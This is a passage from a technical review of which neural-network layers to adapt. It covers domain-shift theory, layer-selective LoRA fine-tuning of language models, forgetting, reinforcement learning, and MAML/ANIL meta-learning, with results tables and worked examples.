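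Their proof that the first layer of a two-layer network can undo a distortion of the inputs has a counterpart for changes in the correct outputs. A network with one unit in each layer illustrates both. It computes v × max(b × x, 0), and training it to output x for positive inputs x has set v and b to 1.

Suppose the new domain reverses the sign of the inputs, so that −2 should now give 2. The first layer turns −2 into 0, and no value of v can turn 0 into 2, but setting b to −1 fixes this. Suppose instead that the answers reverse sign, so that 2 should give −2. With v at 1, no value of b can produce −2, because the first layer's output is never negative, but setting v to −1 works. Lee and colleagues proved that the last layer can always correct a shift that multiplies every answer by a constant, but the first layer cannot always do so.

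They also proved that full fine-tuning can be worse than tuning only the first layer, even though it can reach every solution that first-layer tuning can. The proof concerns linear networks fine-tuned on a few target examples whose inputs vary in directions absent from the source data. Tuning the first layer alone learns the new directions and brings the target error to zero. Full fine-tuning also changes the last layer, which then no longer fits the first layer in directions that the few examples don't cover, and the target error stays above zero throughout training. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

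### Where the shift enters

These results suggest that the layer to change is the one where the shift enters the network's computation. Lee and colleagues justify this by arguing that the process that produces data has separate steps, and that a shift usually alters only one. A classifier works backwards from the data to the label, so only the part of the network that reverses the altered step should need to change.

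The rule helps explain several earlier results. Separating the lower layers worked best for computer-generated and real drones, which differ mainly in low-level appearance. Separating the upper layers worked best for Amazon and webcam images, whose differences Rozantsev and colleagues judged to be more complex than lighting. This may also be why aligning only the upper layers did well on Office-31. AdaBN's finding that the domain is visible at every depth is consistent with the rule, because a change at the pixels, like the swapped colour channels in the camera example, affects every layer unless the bottom one corrects it.

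This also means the layer whose activations differ most between domains may not be the best one to change. Li and colleagues measured similar gaps between Amazon and webcam images in a shallow layer (0.072) and a deep one (0.061), so the size of the gap would give no reason to prefer the upper layers.

The rule is harder to use in advance because it requires knowing where the shift occurs. This is obvious for corrupted images and reversed labels, but Lee and colleagues classified the hospital and satellite shifts by intuition. They tried to automate the choice by basing each layer's learning rate on the size of its gradient relative to its weights. This matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets in a single run, but on CIFAR-Flip it reached 87.7%, far below the 93.8% from tuning the last layer.

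Work from 2025 and 2026 gives the rule mixed and indirect support. The best CLIP layer for detecting AI-generated images varied between test sets, as the rule would predict, but those classifiers used a layer's features without changing them. The rule leaves out the effect of pre-training that *IRIS* found. It also conflicts with the medical imaging review's advice to freeze the lower layers, but so does the result on the hospital images, where tuning the first layer worked best.

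### Learning the bias from other classes

Siry and colleagues tried to learn a suitable bias from data instead of choosing it by hand. They used images of 345 classes in six domains, with photographs as the source and each of the other domains in turn as the target. Each training task had ten classes. An inner loop trained a classifier on photographs of those classes, and an outer loop adjusted its starting weights so that the trained classifier did better on the target domain, such as sketches. This is MAML with different domains in the inner and outer loops. They meta-trained on 200 classes and tested on tasks made from the others, again training the classifier only on photographs.

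The meta-learned starting weights beat every alternative tested. On quick line drawings, they reached 54.2% accuracy, compared with 30.0% for the best alternative, pre-training combined with the reversed gradient. On paintings, sketches, clip art and infographics, they beat the best alternative by 3.6 to 10.5 points. Ordinary pre-training on the same 200 classes in both domains, followed by fine-tuning on photographs, was no better on average than starting from random weights. The gain therefore depended on optimising the starting weights for how well they would work after training, not just on having seen labelled target images.

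The method needs labelled target images of other classes, and the bias it learns is for one pair of domains. To reduce computation, Siry and colleagues also kept a ResNet-18 body frozen and meta-learned only the classifier above it. Their result shows that the upper part of a network can store a useful way of adapting to a new domain, but they did not test whether the lower layers would store it better.

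## Which layers to fine-tune in large language models

When a new camera swaps two colour channels, the shift clearly enters at the network's first layers. In language models, it is harder to tell which layers a new task affects. Learning to solve school maths problems step by step may change what information the model takes from the text, how it combines that information and how it words the answer. Engineers first relied on rules of thumb taken from the layer-specialisation hypothesis. Since 2025, several groups have tested which layers improve performance when trained.

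### Smaller steps below, and the head first

Howard and Ruder's ULMFiT (2018), a method for fine-tuning a language model to classify text, gave lower layers smaller learning rates and unfroze the layers gradually, starting from the top. A fixed ratio between neighbouring layers' learning rates compounds with depth, so it has a much larger effect in a deep model than in ULMFiT's network, which had only a few layers. If each layer's learning rate is half that of the layer above it, a layer ten places below the top has about a thousandth of the top layer's rate, and most of a 32-layer model is practically frozen.

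Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuning the whole network from the start can distort good features. A text classifier needs a new head, which starts with random weights, and the body receives its gradient through that head. Early in training, the body therefore adjusts to a head that is still wrong. The remedy is to train the head first with the body frozen, then fine-tune everything.

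Suppose the body computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with both weights at 1, and the head multiplies it by v. The correct answer is x₁ + x₂, so v should be 1, but the new head starts at 0.2. In every training example x₂ happens to be 0. Training all the weights together with small gradient descent steps raises v to only 0.79 and b₁ to 1.26. This fits the training examples, since 0.79 × 1.26 is about 1, but b₂ is still 1, so the model outputs 0.79 instead of 1 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Training the head first brings v to 1 and the loss to zero, so fine-tuning all the weights afterward doesn't change the body.

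Lee and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning can fail in a similar way, fitting the few available examples but breaking the match between layers elsewhere. Most language models now answer by generating text, so fine-tuning keeps their existing head. A randomly initialized head is mainly a problem when engineers attach a new classifier.

### What it means to put LoRA in some layers

The addition that LoRA trains for each frozen weight matrix W₀ is a scaled product of two thin matrices, B and A:

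W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is a small number such as 32, and α is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA with rank 32 trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

An engineer can make these additions in only some layers. In a 32-layer model, an addition in layer 10 changes the input to the 22 frozen layers after it, while one in layer 32 changes only the input to the output head.

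### The last layers move most and help least

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared base models with versions fine-tuned on example answers, using the OLMo2 family (1 to 32 billion weights) and Mistral-7B. In the largest model, CKA similarity to the base model stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. In the 13-billion-weight model, the weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early layers.

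On the usual reading, one should therefore adapt the last layers. The paper tested this by dividing each model into five equal parts and training LoRA in some of them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On OLMo2-7B, training only the second fifth from the bottom gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for LoRA in every layer. (The paper calls this part "upper-middle", but its own numbering puts it 20% to 40% of the way up.) On the 13B model, training the middle three fifths gave 30%, compared with 27% for all layers. On the 32B model, training the second and third fifths gave 32%, compared with 29% for all layers.

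Fine-tuning only the bottom fifth or only the top fifth of the layers gave the worst results. The bottom fifth gave 22% on the 13B model and 25% on the 32B model. The top fifth gave 13.5% on the 1B model, compared with 19% for LoRA in all layers.

The researchers also divided the 13B model into tenths and trained each tenth separately on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the lowest tenth to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the highest. They recommend tuning the layers between 20% and 80% of the depth. An upper limit of about 60% seems to fit their results better, because the seventh tenth did no better than the lowest and the eighth did worse, at 42.2%.

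A further experiment, which exchanged groups of layers between the base and fine-tuned models, adds almost no evidence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, exchanging the first or last fifth of the 13B model's layers lowered the score by 0.001 or 0.002, and exchanging middle layers raised it by 0.003, a change of at most three questions in a thousand.

Gurses, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DiaBlo*, found a much larger difference with a method that cuts each weight matrix into a grid of blocks and trains only the blocks on the diagonal. With a 64 by 64 grid, this means training one weight in 64. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, on GSM8K, training one group of eight layers at a time.

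| Layers trained | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.67 |
| 8–15 | 58.92 |
| 16–23 | 40.47 |
| 24–31 | 31.63 |

With diagonal blocks in every layer, the method reached 67.68% in a separate comparison, so restricting it to some layers lowered accuracy in this case. In both studies, training only the top layers worked badly. The bottom layers were the best group to train in Llama3-8B but among the worst in OLMo2. The studies used different models and different methods, so it isn't clear which explains the difference.

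### Forgetting and the format of answers

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, also measured what a model loses when it learns new skills. They used LLaVA-OneVision, which connects an image encoder to the 28-layer language model Qwen2-7B, and taught it five skills in sequence: naming birds, counting objects, answering pathology questions, reading text in images and reading clocks. They tracked its other abilities with eight general benchmarks.

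Training only the last five layers of the language model taught it very little. Training only the first 23 taught it about as much as training all 28, and sometimes more, with much less forgetting. This is good evidence that the model can learn these skills without training the last five layers. It is weaker evidence about which of the earlier layers to train, because the first 23 hold over four-fifths of the weights in the stack.

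When all of the model's weights could change, its average score on the general benchmarks fell from about 76% to 63% after it learned to count, then rose to 74% after it trained on pathology questions. Pathology training could hardly have restored lost knowledge of charts and diagrams, so most of that knowledge must have survived the counting training.

Zhu and colleagues found that the model had picked up the format of the counting answers. When asked to describe a photograph of knitted boots, it reported that there were 2 boots. They measured how much probability each model gave to number words while writing captions. Across methods and stages of training, that probability had a rank correlation of −0.84 with scores on the general benchmarks. They also calculated how each layer's changes affected the scores of output words, and the last four or five layers accounted for most of the shift.

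Results depend on which parts of each layer are trained, as well as on depth. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part. In the feed-forward part, two matrices detect patterns and a third adds the result to the signal passed up the network. The table gives the results, in percentage points, of training different parts in every layer, averaged over three orderings of the five skills.

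| Part of the language model trained | Gain on the skill being taught | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward part | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward part without the writing matrix | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention part | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Freezing the writing matrix removed most of the forgetting while barely reducing the gain, without excluding any layer from fine-tuning. The trade-off was less favourable in another model, LLaVA-NeXT, where freezing that matrix reduced the drop in general benchmark scores from 16.3 to 8.7 points but also cut the gain from 34.9 to 28.0.

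### Choosing layers by sensitivity

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, chose layers by measurement instead of by position. For each layer they computed an empirical Fisher score, the average squared gradient of its weights:

I = (1 / Nd) Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / ∂θⱼ)²

Here N is the number of training examples, d is the number of weights θⱼ in the layer, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer yᵢ for the prompt xᵢ. A high score means small changes to the layer's weights strongly affect that probability.

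Computing gradients for a large model takes a lot of computation, so they replaced the Fisher score with a measure that takes less, the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output activations at the prompt's last token. A layer that barely changes the direction of its input has a similarity close to 1. Layers with low similarity tended to have high Fisher scores, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91 across four models and two tasks. They then trained LoRA only in layers with a similarity below 0.85.

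The table shows average accuracy (%) after fine-tuning on maths problems. The commonsense questions test what the model retains.

| Model | Maths: LoRA in all layers | Maths: selected layers | Commonsense: before tuning | Commonsense: LoRA in all layers | Commonsense: selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.8 | 52.2 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 66.9 | 59.1 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
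| Llama-3-8B | 64.0 | 64.8 | 32.0 | 25.4 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.4 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 37.0 | 46.2 |

The choice of layers affected retention much more than maths, where it made little difference. On Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen layers gave 51.4% on maths and 27.1% on commonsense questions, so most of the retention gain there came from the selection rule.

The retention scores also partly reflect answer format. Llama-3-8B scored 32.0% on the commonsense questions before tuning and 61.7% after ordinary LoRA training on code. The training probably taught it to answer in a form the test could mark, rather than improving its common sense.

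Pang and colleagues' rule also seems to conflict with the advice to tune the middle layers. They report that Fisher scores are generally high in the lower layers, decline with depth and rise again in the last few. The rule should therefore favour layers at both ends, where tuning gave the worst results in the OLMo2 experiments. One possible reason is that those experiments trained each end alone, while Pang and colleagues trained the selected layers together. GSM8K scores are not comparable across the studies either. Pang and colleagues measured 59.6% for Llama-3-8B before any tuning, almost as high as Gurses and colleagues' best result from training eight layers, so the prompts or the marking must differ.

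### Why the largest changes are not the most useful

The OLMo2 study suggests that the last layers change most because the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens toward the lower layers. The Fisher scores cast doubt on this as a general explanation, since the gradients in the Llama models were larger in the lower layers than in most of the upper ones. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a layer with small gradients can still change a lot.

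A better explanation is that some changes lower the training loss without affecting whether an answer is right. Supervised fine-tuning weights every token of the example answer equally. Suppose a worked solution has 100 tokens, 90 for wording and layout and 10 for arithmetic. If a change in the last layers cuts the loss on each wording token from 0.5 to 0.1, the average loss falls by 0.36, but the model is no better at maths. A change in the middle layers that cuts the loss on each arithmetic token from 2.0 to 0.5 lowers the average by only 0.15, but it may turn wrong solutions into right ones. Training all the layers at once would favour the change in the last layers.

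Late layers are also a poor place to add a missing step, because few layers remain to use its result. If the model has to multiply two numbers and then use the product, a correction lower down can pass the product to many layers that can already use it. This fits the earlier finding that the most useful activations in language models often lie well below the last layer.

Training only some layers can work better than training all of them, possibly because freezing the last layers makes it harder for the model to improve by just copying the wording of the training examples, so training changes the computation in earlier layers more. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

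### Formats, skills and facts

The best layers to train therefore probably depend on what the model has to learn.

To learn a new output format, such as answering with a single number, a model mostly needs to prefer different words among those it could already produce. The last layers can make this change largely by themselves, much as the last layer of an image classifier can correct for reversed labels. The new preference can then spread to tasks where it does harm, as the counting example shows.

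A new input format can call for changes to the embeddings, the bottom layer, which turns each input token into a list of numbers. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, tested Llama 2 7B on puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. On text versions of two visual puzzle sets, the untuned model scored 26.4% on ACRE, where guessing gives 33.3%, and 12.9% on RAVEN, where guessing gives 12.5%. They then froze every transformer layer and trained only the embeddings. This did about as well as LoRA in all layers, which solved both sets perfectly. ARC, a harder set with very long inputs, remained difficult with either method.

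The frozen layers could evidently handle these puzzles once the input was in a suitable form. However, the embeddings learned less about the puzzles than the scores suggest. Yun and colleagues trained them on one RAVEN layout, and the model then needed only 80 examples of a new layout to perform about as well as one trained on all 8,000. Training on the first layout with randomly shuffled answers prepared the model almost as well, so most of the benefit came from familiarity with the tokens rather than the logic of the puzzles.

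The lower and middle layers look most useful for learning a new skill, which means combining information in a new way. The maths results from OLMo2 and Llama3-8B support this, although a model that has seen many maths problems in pretraining may be improving an old skill. Clock reading is a clearer example of a new skill. LLaVA-OneVision scored 1.1% before fine-tuning, and training only the attention part of its language model added 56 points with no real loss on the general benchmarks. Training only the image encoder added 12.7 points. It seems that the encoder's output already contained much of the information the language model needed, and that the language model had to learn to use it.

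Evidence on which layers to fine-tune is weakest when the goal is to teach a model new facts. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which feed-forward layers act as memories, matching patterns and retrieving associated words. Their pathology results fit this, because training the attention part added 14.4 points and training the feed-forward part added 26.5, a wider relative gap than for any of the other four skills. These results help in choosing which part of a layer to train, but they give little guidance on depth. The OLMo2 study suggests that new knowledge settles in the middle layers, but its evidence comes mainly from tests of maths and toxicity.

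### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on rewards instead of example answers. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each question, a checker scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Wording that appears in both right and wrong answers should gain little probability, so there is less reason to expect training to concentrate on the last layers.

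*When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) reports results consistent with this. It cites earlier work showing that 30% of the layers can account for more than 80% of the gradient under supervised fine-tuning. Under GRPO, the top 30% accounted for only 35.7%, slightly more than an even share. Reducing the LoRA rank from 32 to 20 in the layers with the smallest gradients lowered test accuracy but did not change the training reward. Choosing layers by gradient size, as Pang and colleagues' method does indirectly, may therefore work for supervised training but fail for GRPO.

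Studies differ on which layers reinforcement learning changes most. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on noughts and crosses, and found that activations reorganised most in the middle layers, around layer 12 of the 1.5-billion-weight model, while the early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. In a 40-layer chess model, *The Weight of Silence* (2026) found weight changes of similar size in every layer, with a mild rise in the top third. Neither result identifies the best layers to train, because both concern how much activations or weights changed.

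*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested which layers reinforcement learning needs in models that answer questions about images. Freezing the late layers substantially reduced performance, while freezing the early layers and training the rest gave better results than training every layer. These results support the older rule of thumb of freezing the bottom layers, but they conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a model can learn well with its last five layers frozen. The type of training or the number of frozen layers could explain the difference. The results are compatible with the failure of top-only training in Llama3-8B, because the late layers may be necessary but not sufficient for learning a task.

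## Meta-learning with a fixed body: MAML and ANIL

The fine-tuning studies started with a pretrained language model and looked for the layers worth training. Meta-learning instead trains a model in advance to adapt to new tasks. Its best-known method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), lets every layer change during adaptation. If the layer-specialisation hypothesis is right, the lower layers should hardly need to change. Two groups tested this in 2019.

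### Training the starting weights

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML and tested it on few-shot tasks, in which a network must learn new classes from a handful of examples. One of their image datasets, miniImageNet, has 100 classes with 600 small photographs each. The network trains on 64 of these classes and is tested on different ones.

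In a 5-way 1-shot task, a program picks five classes at random, say dog, cat, frog, cupcake and phone, and gives the network one labelled photograph of each. The network adapts to these five photographs, called the support set, and then has to classify other photographs of the same five classes, called the query set. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

MAML keeps a single set of starting weights, θ. For each training task i, the inner loop starts from θ and takes a gradient step on the support set:

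θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; supportᵢ)

The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted weights on the query set, adds it up over a small batch of tasks, and changes the starting weights to reduce it:

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σᵢ L(θᵢ′; queryᵢ)

Here L is the loss, and α and β are the two learning rates. MAML then discards the adapted weights θᵢ′ and keeps only the new θ. The inner loop often takes several steps instead of one. Because θᵢ′ depends on θ, the outer gradient has to pass back through the inner loop, which requires second derivatives. First-order MAML omits these derivatives and was nearly as accurate on miniImageNet, with 1-shot accuracy of 48.1% compared with 48.7% for full MAML.

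The network had four convolutional layers and a head. It reached 63.1% accuracy on 5-shot tasks, which provide five labelled photographs per class. A fine-tuning baseline reached 49.8% on these tasks and 28.9% on 1-shot tasks.

Finn and colleagues suggested two reasons why MAML might work. The outer loop may find features that suit many tasks, so that a new task needs little more than a change to the top layer. It may also find weights to which the loss is very sensitive, so that small steps produce large improvements. Under the first explanation, called feature reuse, the inner loop barely changes the body's features. Under the second, called representation change or, in some papers, rapid learning, it changes them substantially.

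### Freezing the body at test time

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tried to find out whether MAML relies on rapid learning or feature reuse. They treated the head separately, because the meaning of its output units changes from task to task. The five units may stand for dog, cat, frog, cupcake and phone in one task, and for airplane, frog, boat, car and pumpkin in the next. Even frog, which appears in both tasks, has moved from the third unit to the second. A network that does not adapt will therefore be right 20% of the time on average, however good its features are. The head has to learn the new assignment, so the open question is whether the body changes too.

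Raghu et al. (2020) trained networks with ordinary MAML on miniImageNet. At test time, they froze the lowest layers in the inner loop and measured accuracy (%), averaged over three training runs.

| Layers frozen at test time | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| 1 | 46.5 | 63.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 46.4 | 62.6 |
| 1 to 3 | 46.3 | 61.2 |
| All four convolutional layers | 46.3 | 61.0 |

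Freezing the whole body lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on 1-shot tasks, little more than the variation between runs. On 5-shot tasks it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and most of that drop came when the third layer was frozen. Adapting the body seems to help a little when there are 25 support photographs instead of five.

The researchers also used canonical correlation analysis to compare each layer's activations before and after adaptation. Similarity was above 0.9 in every layer of the body and below 0.5 in the head, and centered kernel alignment gave the same pattern. The body holds nearly nine-tenths of the network's weights, but they barely changed. These results already held after 10,000 of the 30,000 training steps.

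The similarity scores and the freezing test both give good evidence of feature reuse. But they come from an inner loop with a learning rate of 0.01 and ten steps, which gives the body little opportunity to change. They also don't show whether a larger change to the body would have worked better.

### ANIL and NIL

If the body hardly needs the inner loop at test time, it may not need it in training. Raghu and colleagues tested this with ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop), in which the inner loop changes only the head, both in training and at test time:

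θ_head′ = θ_head − α ∇L(θ; support), while θ_body′ = θ_body

ANIL's outer loop still trains every layer, but it prepares the body for an inner loop that leaves it fixed. The model in the freezing test had been trained with an inner loop that could change the body.

NIL (No Inner Loop) trains the network with ANIL, then removes the head and classifies query photographs without changing any weights. It compares the body's activations for a query photograph with those for each support photograph, using the cosine of the angle between them, and weights the support labels by these cosines. Suppose the body gives (1, 0) for the labelled dog, (0, 1) for the labelled frog and (2, 1) for a new photograph. The cosines are 0.89 with the dog and 0.45 with the frog, so NIL predicts dog.

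The table gives accuracy (%). Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 examples of each character.

| Method | Omniglot 20-way 1-shot | Omniglot 20-way 5-shot | miniImageNet 5-way 1-shot | miniImageNet 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 93.7 | 96.4 | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| ANIL | 96.2 | 98.0 | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| NIL | 96.7 | 98.0 | 48.0 | 62.2 |

ANIL matched or beat MAML on three of the four tests and scored 1.6 points lower on 5-shot miniImageNet, about the same drop as freezing the body had caused. It trained about 1.8 times as fast as MAML and adapted to new tasks more than 4 times as fast. First-order MAML trains nearly as fast as ANIL but adapts no faster than MAML.

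ANIL also did at least as well as MAML on three reinforcement learning problems. On one, where a simulated cheetah has to run in a given direction, ANIL's average reward was 363, compared with 170 for MAML. That gap is weak evidence that ANIL is better, because the researchers' MAML results didn't match those in the original MAML paper and rewards in these problems vary a lot between runs.

### When the fourth layer matters

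Arnold and colleagues ran a similar test at the same time and got a different result for one layer. They used MAML to train a network of four convolutional layers and a head on Omniglot and on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot dataset made from CIFAR-100. Then they froze one layer at a time during adaptation and, in a second set of runs, let only one layer adapt.

Freezing any one of the first three layers made no noticeable difference, but freezing the fourth lowered accuracy. Accuracy reportedly held up as long as the fourth layer could adapt, which would include the run with a frozen head. The head can stay frozen because a network can learn a new assignment of classes in two ways. The head can learn which features indicate a dog, or the layer below can change its features so that dogs activate the unit that now stands for dog. The reassignment argument therefore implies that some part of the network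 must change, but the head must change only if the body stays fixed. BOIL, a later method, adapts the body and keeps the head fixed.

Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers froze the first three layers, let the fourth layer and the head adapt, and added strong noise to the head. They point out that the fourth layer's gradient has to pass through the head.

Arnold and colleagues describe their conclusions as similar to those of the miniImageNet study. The conclusions agree on the first three layers but not on the fourth, and several differences in the set-ups could explain the disagreement.

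| | Raghu and colleagues, miniImageNet | Arnold and colleagues, Omniglot | Arnold and colleagues, CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes per task | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Support images per task | 5 or 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Inner steps at test time | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Inner learning rate | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Signals entering the head | 800 | 64 | 32 |

The inner learning rate is probably the most important factor in how much freezing the body hurts accuracy, because freezing a layer can only hurt much if the inner loop would have changed it. The inner learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is 0.1 on miniImageNet, 2.0 on Omniglot and 1.4 on CIFAR-FS. A head with 32 input features also gets less information than one with 800, so it may depend more on adapting the layer below.

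A third possibility is that the fourth layer mattered because MAML had trained it to change together with the head. Freezing it afterwards would then disrupt their co-adaptation, much as freezing copied layers did in the 2014 experiment. ANIL's Omniglot results support this explanation, because a similar network, also with 64 inputs to its head, did better than MAML without ever adapting its fourth layer. The network may need to adapt that layer only if it was trained to do so. Neither group varied these factors one at a time.

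Some engineers now adapt the head and the layers just below it. In *Few-Shot Left Atrial Wall Segmentation in 3D LGE-MRI via Meta-Learning*, Al-Sanaani, Thornhill and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline the thin wall of the heart's left atrium in MRI scans. The network's lower layers condense a scan, and its upper layers rebuild it at full size. The inner loop changes only the head and the last block before it, and they cite the work on ANIL for this choice.

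With five labelled scans, the overlap between the predicted and true wall was 0.54 for the meta-learned network, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.48 for a fine-tuned network. With 20 scans, the scores were 0.59 and 0.51, and a network trained on all the available labels reached 0.61. Meta-learning had an advantage in this comparison because meta-training included scans with the wall labelled, while the fine-tuned network had been pretrained only on labels of the chamber's interior. The researchers also didn't compare different sets of inner-loop layers, so their results don't show whether they picked the right ones.

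### How adapting the head trains the body

NIL discards the head at test time without losing accuracy, but the head could still matter during training. To test this, Raghu and colleagues trained the same body in six ways, then tested each version with NIL's cosine comparison, so that any difference in accuracy came from the features. The table gives accuracy (%) on miniImageNet.

| How the body was trained | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
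|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| ANIL | 48.0 | 62.2 |
| Ordinary classification of all the training classes | 39.7 | 54.4 |
| Cosine comparison in training too, with no head | 38.3 | 43.0 |
| Not trained (random weights) | 32.9 | 43.2 |
| Multi-task training | 26.5 | 34.2 |

Multi-task training did worse than no training at all. The label is misleading, though, because all the tasks shared one head with five output units, whereas each task had its own head in the multi-task designs described earlier. The network learned all the tasks at once, without an inner loop. A dog may be assigned to any of the five units, depending on the task, so the best the network can do is give every class the same probability. Training therefore pushes the body to ignore what is in the picture. With an inner loop, the head adapts to each task's arbitrary assignment, so the body can learn features that tell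 the classes apart.

Collins, Mokhtari and colleagues (2022), in *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations*, proved a version of this for linear networks. Each of their tasks is to predict a number y from an input x with d components:

y = ⟨B\* w\*ᵢ, x⟩ + noise

The matrix B\* has d rows and k columns, with k much smaller than d, and is the same for all tasks. Each task i has its own vector w\*ᵢ of k numbers, so only the same k directions of the input matter in every task. The network has the same form, with a body B and a head w. If the body learns the right k directions, learning a new task requires on the order of k examples instead of d.

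A small example shows why adapting the head helps. Suppose each input has three unrelated components of equal variance, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The target is x₁ in task 1 and x₂ in task 2, so x₃ is useless for both. The body currently computes f₁ = x₁ + x₃ and f₂ = x₂ − x₃. If the network trains on both tasks with one shared head and no inner loop, its best possible output is ½x₁ + ½x₂. A head that gives each feature a weight of ½ produces this output, because x₃ cancels out. The gradient is then zero, and training stops with x₃ still in both features.

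ANIL starts from the same head but adapts it to each task before measuring the error. With half the squared error as the loss and α = 1, one inner step turns the head into (1, 0) for task 1 and (0, 1) for task 2. The network then outputs x₁ + x₃ on task 1. The useless x₃ term causes an error, so the outer loop reduces its weight in f₁. Task 2 likewise reduces the unwanted weight in f₂. In the first-order version, with β = 0.2 and the loss averaged over the two tasks, each unwanted weight shrinks by a tenth per outer step, from 1 to 0.12 after 20 steps.

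In general, with n tasks whose adapted heads are wᵢ, first-order ANIL updates the body by

B ← B (I − (β/n) Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ) + B\* (β/n) Σ w\*ᵢwᵢᵀ

The first term shrinks the old features and the second adds the right ones. If the adapted heads wᵢ point in k different directions, this happens in all k directions at once. Without an inner loop, every wᵢ is the same w, and the body can improve in at most one direction per step. In practice, w points roughly the same way throughout training, so the other directions never improve.

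The theorem for ANIL assumes that each task offers unlimited data, that the learning rates are small, and that the following conditions hold:

- The true heads w\*ᵢ in every batch spread over all k directions. The average of w\*ᵢw\*ᵢᵀ has no eigenvalue below a positive number μ².
- The head starts at zero, and the body starts with αBᵀB equal to the identity matrix.
- The starting body is not too far from the right one. Distance here is the sine of the largest angle between the directions that B and B\* cover, and it must be at most √0.9, or about 0.95.

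After T outer steps, the distance is then at most

(1 − ½ β α E₀ μ²)^(T − 1), where E₀ = 0.9 − (starting distance)²

The error shrinks exponentially, and faster when the tasks are more diverse. With limited data, ANIL gets close to the right directions with on the order of k³ + k³d/n examples per task, which can be far fewer than d if n is large.

For MAML, Collins and colleagues could prove the same rate only when the body starts much closer to the right directions, and closer still when the tasks are less diverse. When the inner loop also changes the body, the temporary change corrects part of the error, so the outer loop makes a smaller permanent correction. Their simulations suggest that MAML does need the better starting point. With 20 input components, three directions and nearly identical tasks, MAML failed to converge quickly from a random body, at a distance of about 0.99 from the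 right directions, but succeeded from a body at 0.65 to 0.70. First-order MAML failed from both. When the true heads averaged zero, so that the tasks differed more, every meta-learning method found the right directions, but training without an inner loop did not.

This is the clearest account of why a changing head produces a general body, but it assumes that one fixed body suits every task, so it can't show that this is true of real tasks. The random starting body at 0.99 also doesn't meet the condition for ANIL, so the theorem applies less to networks trained from scratch than the paper's title suggests.

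### Ordinary classifiers as rivals

If few-shot learning depends mainly on good features, meta-learning may not be necessary to get them. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared several meta-learning methods under the same conditions with a simple baseline that trains an ordinary classifier and then fits a new head to the support set. With a deeper network, the baseline was competitive with the best meta-learning methods of the time on miniImageNet and on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. When the test classes came from a different domain, the baseline outperformed all the meta-learning methods tested.

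Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, trained a body on the whole meta-training set, with or without labels, and put a linear classifier on top for each new task. This beat the best few-shot methods then available.

These results conflict with the table above, where ordinary classification gave only 39.7%. That figure looks low even for a small four-layer network. Raghu and colleagues quote a comparison by Chen and colleagues in which a baseline that did not meta-learn how to combine the support images reached 48.2% on the same kind of task, while MAML reached 46.5%. The gap between meta-learning and ordinary training therefore probably depends a good deal on how well the ordinary classifier was trained.

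The theorem also gives a reason to expect ordinary classifiers to do well, although Collins and colleagues did not test them. Their failing baseline uses one head for all tasks, whereas an ordinary classifier has separate output weights for each of its 64 classes, which can point in many directions, as the adapted heads do in ANIL.

Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn, in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, compared first-order MAML with a classifier whose body they froze after ordinary training, to find when each does better. They tested both on miniImageNet and CUB, using a four-layer network and two deeper ResNets. MAML did best with the four-layer network, and the ordinary classifier improved as the network got deeper.

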